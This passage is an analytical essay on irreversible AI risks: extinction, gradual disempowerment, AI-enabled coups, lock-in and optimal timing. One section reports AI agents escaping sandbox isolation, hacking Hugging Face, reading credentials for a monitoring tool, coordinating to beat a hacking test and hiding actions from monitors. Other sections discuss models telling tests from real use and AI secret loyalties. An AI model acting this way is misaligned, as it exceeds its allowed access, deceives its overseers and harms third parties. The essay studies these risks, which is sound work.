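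Waiting is worth 32 and deploying now is worth 22, so waiting is better by 10. The information gained by waiting removes a one-in-five chance of losing 100, which raises the value of waiting from 12 to 32. This increase of 20 is the quasi-option value. A planner who overlooked the information would value waiting at only 12, and deploying now would look better.

Now suppose that people could deploy the technology and still stop the harm in time.

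Deploy now, and stop if the news is bad: 10 + (0.8 × 40) = 42

This is Lindblom's method of acting first and making repairs afterwards, and in this example it beats waiting. The argument for caution applies when repair is unavailable, so one can accept it and still think that muddling through is usually right.

The calculation so far has assumed that all the payoffs go to one party. Suppose instead that the 10 goes to today's decision-makers and everything else goes to people not yet born. Let w be the weight the decision-makers give to the later payoffs, where 0 means they ignore them and 1 means they count them as their own. Deploying is then worth 10 + 12w to them and waiting is worth 32w, so they deploy whenever w is below 0.5.

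Parties who give later people a weight of 0.4 care a good deal about them and understand the odds. They still deploy, because they value deploying at 14.8 and waiting at 12.8. As with A and B's project, the people affected later cannot bargain for a higher weight.

The larger the possible disaster, the less weight the parties need to give later people before they choose to wait. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, they wait as soon as w exceeds 0.05. Even slight concern for later people might therefore prevent the worst gambles, provided that decision makers believe the estimates. If the weight is zero, no loss to later people would be large enough to make the parties wait, although an extinction that also killed them would count directly in their own payoffs.

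### Whether waiting teaches anything

In the example, waiting always settles the question, but a real delay may leave everyone as uncertain as before. Let q be the chance that waiting reveals the outcome, and suppose that if it doesn't, the government deploys later at the original odds. Waiting is then worth 12 + 20q, so it beats deploying at once only if q is above 0.5. For parties who also discount later people, waiting is better only if q times w is above 0.5. If both are 0.7, the product is 0.49, so these parties deploy at once.

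In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a rule against trying anything until it has been shown to be safe can prevent people from finding out what is safe. He preferred many small trials, which build knowledge and resources for coping with dangers that nobody predicted. The history of pesticides gives his view some support. Morone and Woodhouse note that houseflies in Sweden had become resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there. Research on resistance then led scientists to look for less persistent chemicals and biological methods of control. They might have learned some of this without spraying anything, but it would probably have taken longer.

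Wildavsky's case depends on whether a small trial risks only a small harm. Suppose the government first allows a pilot at a tenth of full scale, which yields 1 at once and reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, full deployment follows and yields the 40. If the harm also shrinks to a tenth, the pilot risks a loss of only 10 and is worth 1 + 32 − 2, or 31, nearly as much as waiting for an answer that arrives by itself. But if the pilot can set off the whole loss of 100, it is worth only 1 + 32 − 20, or 13. That is less than the 22 from going ahead at full scale, because the pilot runs the same risk for a tenth of the immediate benefit. An organism that spreads by itself could pose this kind of risk, which is why the feeble bacteria mattered so much in the DNA experiments.

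Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), though he accepts that it can be worth paying to keep options open. Money spent on equipment to reduce a danger may be unrecoverable if the danger turns out to be slight. Patients who die while regulators study a useful drug never benefit from its approval. In the example, waiting is worth less than deploying now if the chance of losing the later benefit during the delay exceeds about 31 percent.

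Sunstein's point rules out treating delay as automatically safe, but it does not make all irreversible losses alike. If patients die because a regulator is slow, their families and other patients can demand faster approval of the next drug, and they have often done so. The deaths are irreversible, but the people who remain can still correct the policy. No such correction would be possible after extinction, or after a delay that let somebody else establish lock-in.

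Recent economic models apply these ideas to AI, and they differ mainly in how they assume people learn. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model an economy in which a new technology raises productivity but may do serious damage. Society learns about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly, much like parties with a low w.

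Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), asks what happens if people learn about the harms only by using AI. Delay then postpones this learning as well as the benefits, so the model generally favors faster adoption, which reveals problems sooner and lets regulators react. The argument is stronger if people can later withdraw the AI they have adopted. It also depends on people being able to detect the harm while it is still small enough to survive, since otherwise faster adoption only makes the harm happen sooner.

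## Which AI outcomes would leave no later correction

People can detect and survive most of the harm that AI does today. If a company's hiring software turns down every applicant over 50, the applicants can sue and the company can replace the software, much as litigation ended Robodebt. Researchers have described several outcomes that later people could not correct in this way. These outcomes differ in which of the five conditions would fail first.

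| Outcome | What would fail first | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after loss of control | People can no longer change the decision | They no longer exist |
| Gradual loss of influence | People hold less and less that others need | They find it harder to organize, and in the end cannot change decisions |
| Seizure of power with AI | People cannot organize and hold nothing the new rulers need | They cannot change decisions while the regime lasts |
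| Lock-in | The same, with no prospect that the regime will weaken | Later generations inherit the regime |
| Release of model weights | Nobody can withdraw the model | People can still organize against the harm, if they survive it |

### Extinction after loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like current methods. Developers train AI systems on vast amounts of data without specifying, or fully understanding, what the systems will end up pursuing. A superintelligence with aims its makers never intended could take the resources people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from retraining it or switching it off. People would therefore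 lose the ability to reverse the decision to build it before anyone had died, even if they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect trial and error to prevent this. Before is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After begins once it is strong enough. Developers can test their methods of alignment (giving an AI the aims its makers intend) only in Before, but the methods have to work in After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before giving him the country. His neighbors can still beat him up, so his good behavior in the town reveals little about what he would do with an army.

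Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI people need to worry about is one they can't fool. Others propose building several superintelligences to police one another, but that arrangement would also have to work the first time. Even extensive successful testing may not be enough. Newton's physics passed many tests but still fails near the speed of light, and one of the few early signs that the theory was flawed was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

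The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who was working at OpenAI at the time, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that developers release successive generations of models, each more capable than the last, into a world where their behavior has real consequences. People could therefore learn something from each generation about the next. This is a good argument if the opportunities open to an AI grow as gradually as its abilities. But they may appear suddenly, just as a plotter's support can grow a little every week until it is enough for a coup.

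According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The answers affect how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still accept that nobody could correct it afterwards.

### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen in small steps, with no single breakthrough. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does the same work more cheaply, each employer and agency has a good reason to use it, and each then needs people a little less.

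Nash's bargaining model shows how people could lose influence while keeping all their rights. In the earlier example, A could earn 20 without a deal, so it got 60 of the 100 and B got 40. Suppose A is a firm and B is its workers. If AI lets the firm make 90 without them, the workers' share falls from 40 to 5. They can still strike, but a strike now costs the firm little.

A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from AI systems would have less to fear from its citizens. Citizens could protest at any stage, but they would have less leverage the longer they waited, and they might lose the money and independent media they needed to organize. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who lose their jobs to AI cannot afford what they need to survive.

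Unlike a sudden takeover, this process would be reversible for most of its course. A government could tax AI, restrict it or share out the proceeds while voters still had the power to demand it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment might well provoke a revolt that stopped the process. For the scenario to happen, the losses must be too slow, or the compensations too pleasant, for people to revolt in time. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can avoid the outcome by limiting the influence of AI and strengthening their own.

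### Seizure of power and lock-in

Dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. The Soviet hard-liners who tried to take power in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, allowing a small group or even one person to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to try.

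They describe three ways AI would make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. And a few people might have sole access to AI that outperforms the best human experts in strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Citizens would probably notice a coup, but not in time to prevent it if the AI systems involved were secretly loyal to the plotters. Afterwards the regime could use AI to read citizens' messages and break up any opposition, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did the work. But a coup alone need not be permanent, because dictators grow old, quarrel with their allies and lose wars.

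Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether a regime with AGI could escape the threats that have undone past institutions, including foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, rebellion, and technological or social changes that favor new values. Such a regime could keep many digital copies of its founders' values and repair any damaged ones. AI systems that never aged could apply those values to new cases. If the police and army consisted of such systems, rebels could not recruit from them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to last for millions of years, but they don't claim that anyone will build one.

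Foreign intervention looks like the hardest threat to remove, because a rival power could have advanced AI too. Some definitions of lock-in assume there are no rivals. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, reports that Riedel describes it as a world with a single highest decision-making agency whose values never change. The survey also gives a broader definition that counts anything very likely to stay true for a very long time. That would include a ban on slavery that lasted forever because nobody wanted to lift it. The losers, by contrast, want to change something and cannot.

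In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this may be the most important century in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later published a much more thorough report, but nobody can test a claim about institutions that last for millions of years. The losers' problem does not depend on lock-in lasting that long. If a regime lasted 200 years, several generations would live and die under it without a chance to change it.

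### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards. OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that nobody can retract such weights. OpenAI released the model the following month.

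Releasing a model publicly is irreversible, but most of the harm that might follow is not. If criminals use a public model to find flaws in hospital software, the hospitals will know they have been attacked and can repair the software and lobby for help with their defenses. A release would prevent later correction only if someone could use the model to do something that could not be corrected, such as starting a pandemic that killed nearly everyone.

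### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Many researchers expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct its harms as they appear. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes "We have work to do but we're on track" about the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks.

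Slow adoption would help most against a gradual loss of influence, because people would have more time to organize while employers and governments still needed them. But it would not change the direction of the process, which Kulveit and colleagues already assume happens in small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks like this one.

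Slow adoption helps much less against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They say their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs. A company has to build products and reorganize its work before it benefits much from a new AI capability, but an attacker can use it at once. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much societies invest in defense.

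Their main example is the internet, which let malicious programs spread from computer to computer. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Societies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For years, there have been freely available automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can. Defenders made better use of these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

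Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they say the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. But they consider restricting the release of models worse. Public models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would gain a few months, and a government that wanted more time would need ever more intrusive powers. To guard against biological attacks, they would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

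This argument is persuasive for released weights, though a delay of a few months can be useful if defenders use it. It is less persuasive for extinction or lock-in, because resilience depends on people surviving the initial harm with the means to recover. Slow adoption also doesn't delay what happens inside an AI company before it releases a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. It reported wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control was. The report calls the policy problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments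 may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for stronger evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, did escape their developer's control for a time. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

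Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the research institute METR. About 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking test. Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents still ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

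The correction that followed met all five conditions. Hugging Face's security staff detected and contained the intrusion. The company made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI then traced the agents to its own models. Hugging Face could embarrass a much larger company, and both could still close the gaps the agents had used. But the first effective response came from the victim, even though OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

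OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs later continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold, and work on some customer products never stopped. The runs used reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*.

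The attack also led other companies to look for similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its model Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta disclosed a case in August. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Without the journalists' questions, people outside those companies might have learned of it later.

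In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. On 28 September it had also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

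Outsiders could check only some of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

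### Promises that companies can change

OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and it decided when to end them. Anthropic's conduct shows how little a voluntary commitment secures. It had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on, which is the prisoner's dilemma again, this time among companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, after disclosing break-ins by its own models, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

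By the end of November, Anthropic had changed course. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but said that companies needed to slow down. He proposed laws to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on using AI to build its successors. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei said that no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment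 to the company.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before building anything more powerful, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes the company's declaration that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted common standards partly because its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Caution may not always be such a disadvantage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, less than two weeks after going public.

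### Whether small failures give warning of large ones

The events of 2026 are good evidence that people can correct AI errors that leave people in control. Companies changed their practices within weeks and found flaws they would probably have missed without the attack. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience and Barak on learning from each generation of models. The agents also misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to stop them, as one would hope if early models give warning of what later ones might do.

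How much a clean test result should reassure developers depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would take over if it could. They test it and find nothing wrong, as they always would with a safe model. If half of all dangerous models would fail the test, the clean result lowers the chance to about 11 percent. If only one in 20 would fail, the chance is still about 19 percent.

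The July attack suggests that the share is not tiny, at least for models like those. But the agents were mostly trying to beat a test, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a model that understands its situation well enough to behave until it can win. Such a model would have produced no incident for Hugging Face to detect. Developers could also unknowingly make the problem worse by training models only against the misbehavior that monitors catch. Nobody can estimate how many models would wait for a better opportunity from the number of incidents detected so far.

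## How far the interests of living people protect later ones

An AI that hid its aims until it could take over would kill living people too, which is the best reply to the worry that nobody can bargain for the unborn. If AI could cause extinction within a few decades, about eight billion people would have strong reason to prevent it, and they have votes, money, labor and lawyers. Even a 30-year-old woman who cares only about herself wants to reach 70. If people like her keep humanity alive for their own sakes, later generations get their chance to exist even if nobody spoke for them.

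In Gardiner's model, each generation takes a benefit and leaves the harm to its successors. Extinction doesn't fit this model, because nobody alive in 2040 could pass on the harm of an extinction in 2040. If living people want about as much safety as later people would want them to have, and can get it, then future generations may not need separate representation on extinction.

### Ties between overlapping generations

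Some dangers would arrive only after most of today's adults have died. Gauthier hoped that overlap between generations would help with these, and the philosopher Joseph Heath has defended a similar idea. In a pension system, for example, today's workers support today's retired people and expect the next generation to support them in turn. If they left their successors a ruined economy, they would put their own pensions at risk. Their successors will have the same reason to look after the generation that follows, so cooperation can extend forward among people who never meet.

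This gives the young some power over the old, but only for harm that occurs while both are alive. Suppose a decision made in 2030 does no damage until 2150. People who retire in 2060 or 2090 will still get their pensions. By the time anyone has a reason to withhold support, the people who made the decision will be long dead.

Care for descendants may reach further, since parents don't usually expect repayment. Thompson considers the argument that later people are protected because citizens are replaced gradually and care about their grandchildren, and finds it insufficient. He writes that these connections become "weaker and more indeterminate" the further ahead we look, while many policies have their largest effects after a century or more. He also points out that a country's distant future citizens are as likely to descend from foreigners as from its present citizens. Someone who wants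 to provide for her own descendants in 2200 doesn't know whether she will have any or where they will live.

### How much risk a living person would accept

Even when the danger is close, wanting to survive does not settle how much risk to run, because AI might also give living people something they badly want. Suppose a person has 40 years left. If AI succeeds, she gets 80. If it kills everyone, she gets none. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone. She does better on average by going ahead if

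(1 − p) × 80 > 40

so she accepts any risk below 50 percent.

Suppose there are also 4,000 units of later life, which will exist if people refuse the AI or if they build it and it succeeds. Refusing is then worth 4,040 and success is worth 4,080, so the highest acceptable risk is 40 ÷ 4,080, or about 1 percent. Later people risk losing everything in this gamble with no possible gain. If success also raises the 4,000 to 6,000, they can gain too, and the limit rises to about 34 percent.

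A person who cares about her descendants, but less with each generation, falls between these cases. If the 4,000 units are 50 later lives of 80 years, one per generation, and her concern halves with each one, she counts the next life as 40 units, the one after as 20, and so on, for a total of about 80.

| What the person counts | If people refuse | If AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
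| Her own life | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Her own life and later lives, with concern halving each generation | 120 | 160 | 25% |
| Everyone equally, if AI does not improve later lives | 4,040 | 4,080 | 1% |
| Everyone equally, if AI raises later life to 6,000 | 4,040 | 6,080 | 34% |

Her love for her children and grandchildren halves the risk she will accept, but adding another million generations after them would barely change the 25 percent.

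These numbers rest on the assumptions that a year is worth the same whoever lives it, that people judge a gamble by its average result, and that humanity faces no other threat of extinction. Another assumption is that the 4,000 units count, which some person-affecting views deny because nobody yet exists to lose them. The last is that refusal means giving up the gain forever. If people could refuse now and build a safer AI later, the person with 40 years left might miss the benefit, but most later people would still get it.

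### Jones on growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models a more realistic version of this choice. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a risk of extinction for each year society uses it. Jones tries yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, figures he admits he made up. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

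Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. Suppose the extra growth is 10 percent and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. A 2 percent risk is then equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, so society should stop at once. With a 1 percent risk the loss is only 6 percent, and society should go ahead. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and even with a 1 percent risk society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

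How long society runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. Society then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

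In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent, or consumption becomes infinite at once, and lifespans may double. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
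|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but doubled lifespans justify a risk of more than one in four. More consumption does little for people who already have plenty, while extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

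Jones counts everyone alive at each date, including people born later, but discounts the future. With his main figures, the welfare of the whole population a century from now gets about 14 percent of the weight of the same welfare today. A lower discount rate makes society more cautious if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives. For γ = 2, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also doubles lifespans, a lower discount rate raises the limit to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too and, with the birth rate fixed, the population grows faster.

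To show that this does not depend on population growth, Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan and nobody discounts the future, a risk of up to 50 percent is acceptable. The earlier example gives the same answer if AI doubles the 4,000 units along with the living person's 40. So counting later people does not always favor caution, but it does when they gain proportionally less from the gamble than the living do, or when they could get the same gain by waiting. Jones leaves out the second possibility, though he notes that it might be best to delay AI until it is safer.

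### Bostrom on waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be best for only the people who already exist, although his earlier work did much to draw attention to the value of the far future. He compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years, compared with the 40 years the average person now has left. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97 percent. Even if it extended the 40 years only to 60, that threshold would be one in three.

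Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should launch at such odds, because waiting may make AI safer. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. According to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, living people should wait about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Either way, the risk at launch is about 19 percent. Discounting later years of life by 3 percent a year lengthens the waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 15 percent.

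Living people stop waiting while the risk is still this high because they may die before the launch. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year. When the risk is 19 percent, another year of research improves her chance of surviving the launch by only about the same amount.

Humanity as a whole does not age in this way. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful AI would remove them. If the only aim were humanity's survival, the best time to launch would be when the risk from AI had fallen to just under 1 percent. A fall from 50 percent to that level would take about 38 years, four times as long as the living people in Bostrom's analysis would wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks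 than humanity should. Living people would therefore want some protection, as in the shared-danger reply, but they might want much less than later people need.

Living people also disagree among themselves. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He notes that grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but that the young also have parents and grandparents they would like to save. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

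They cancel out only because everyone is already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that he cares about future generations and that the model does not account for this. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not defend the view that the interests of existing people are the only correct standard. He wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated ethical view implies. In a 2003 paper he had used the other standard and found that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

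Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each living person faces the same odds of dying in either case. The cases differ for later people, because if only 10 percent died, the survivors could have children, work out what had gone wrong and change it. Jones acknowledges that many people would not consider the two risks equal, and that this could justify more caution.

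### What people tell pollsters

Americans seem to want more caution than they are getting. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The interviews took place on 24–28 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which may have made respondents more cautious.

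People can want to slow AI without wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China, and that it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. These results are at least consistent with Jones and Bostrom, who also describe living people as wanting AI's medical benefits.

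Earlier polls asked people to choose between speed and care. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters interviewed in December 2025 favored careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a May 2025 poll by Axios and Harris, 77 percent preferred companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent preferred speed despite the mistakes. The wording probably increased support for care, since few people would say they favor mistakes.

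If people followed Bostrom's account of their interests, the old would be in more of a hurry for AI than the young. Some polls offer limited support for this. In the AP-NORC survey, 70 percent of people under 30 were worried about the speed of AI development, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Fox found a similar difference. But older people were more cautious in the Axios Harris poll, where 91 percent of baby boomers preferred the slower course, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). CBS found that views did not closely follow age. In three of these polls, a majority of every age group wanted care or thought AI was moving too fast, so few older people seem to be impatient for a cure for aging, perhaps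 because they don't expect AI to provide one.

None of these results separates fear for oneself from concern for people not yet born, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about her job. Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked directly about human extinction, and a comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quotes their finding that, when asked in the simplest way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". That fits Parfit's guess that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and one that kills everyone. Another commenter replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Both commenters could be right, because people may think the end of humanity terrible and still give it little weight against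 a treatment for their parents' Alzheimer's disease.

Public concern also has to become policy. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, agree that existential risks threaten present and future people alike, but doubt that democracies handle them well. A voter who spends months studying AI safety bears the whole burden herself, but her vote almost never changes the result. Democracies are also biased toward the present, and large groups are hard to organize when each member's effort makes little difference. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know of a better system.

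In American polls, a majority want AI to slow down, but they have no obvious party to vote for. Pointer reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither. Members of both parties have proposed laws, but Congress was unlikely to pass any of them soon.

### Where present and future interests part

The interests of living and future people coincide most when a danger is sudden and near and brings no benefit. Nobody gains from a laboratory accident that releases a deadly virus, and living people would want to prevent it even if they expected to have no descendants. If AI is dangerous and might also let people live much longer, both groups still want it to be safe, but living people may accept a 19 percent risk when later people would want them to wait until it fell to 1 percent.

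When lock-in is slow, living people may have nothing to fear from it. The person whose concern halves with each generation would accept an arrangement that gives her 10 extra units but halves the value of every life from the fourth generation on. Later people would lose 1,880 units, but she counts that loss as only 5. She need not be selfish to accept, and her children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren would lose nothing by her choice.

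Living people would resist a tyranny that began next year, but they have much less reason to resist institutions that will become oppressive after their deaths. For example, voters might welcome AI systems that run the government well and enforce the values most people hold today. Only their distant successors, with different values or new grievances, would discover that they couldn't change these systems.

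Whether the interests of living people protect later generations from a gradual loss of influence depends on how fast it happens. Living workers would resist losing their jobs within ten years, but if the same loss took 150 years, each generation might find its own small share worth accepting.

Someone who expected to live for 1,400 years would have a selfish reason to care about the year 2200, and would be alive to object if things went wrong. But rulers would live longer too. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that life extension, along with AI surveillance, could let dictators hold power for a very long time. Life extension makes the gamble attractive to living people, but it would also delay dictators' natural deaths, which are among the few things that have reliably ended dictatorships.

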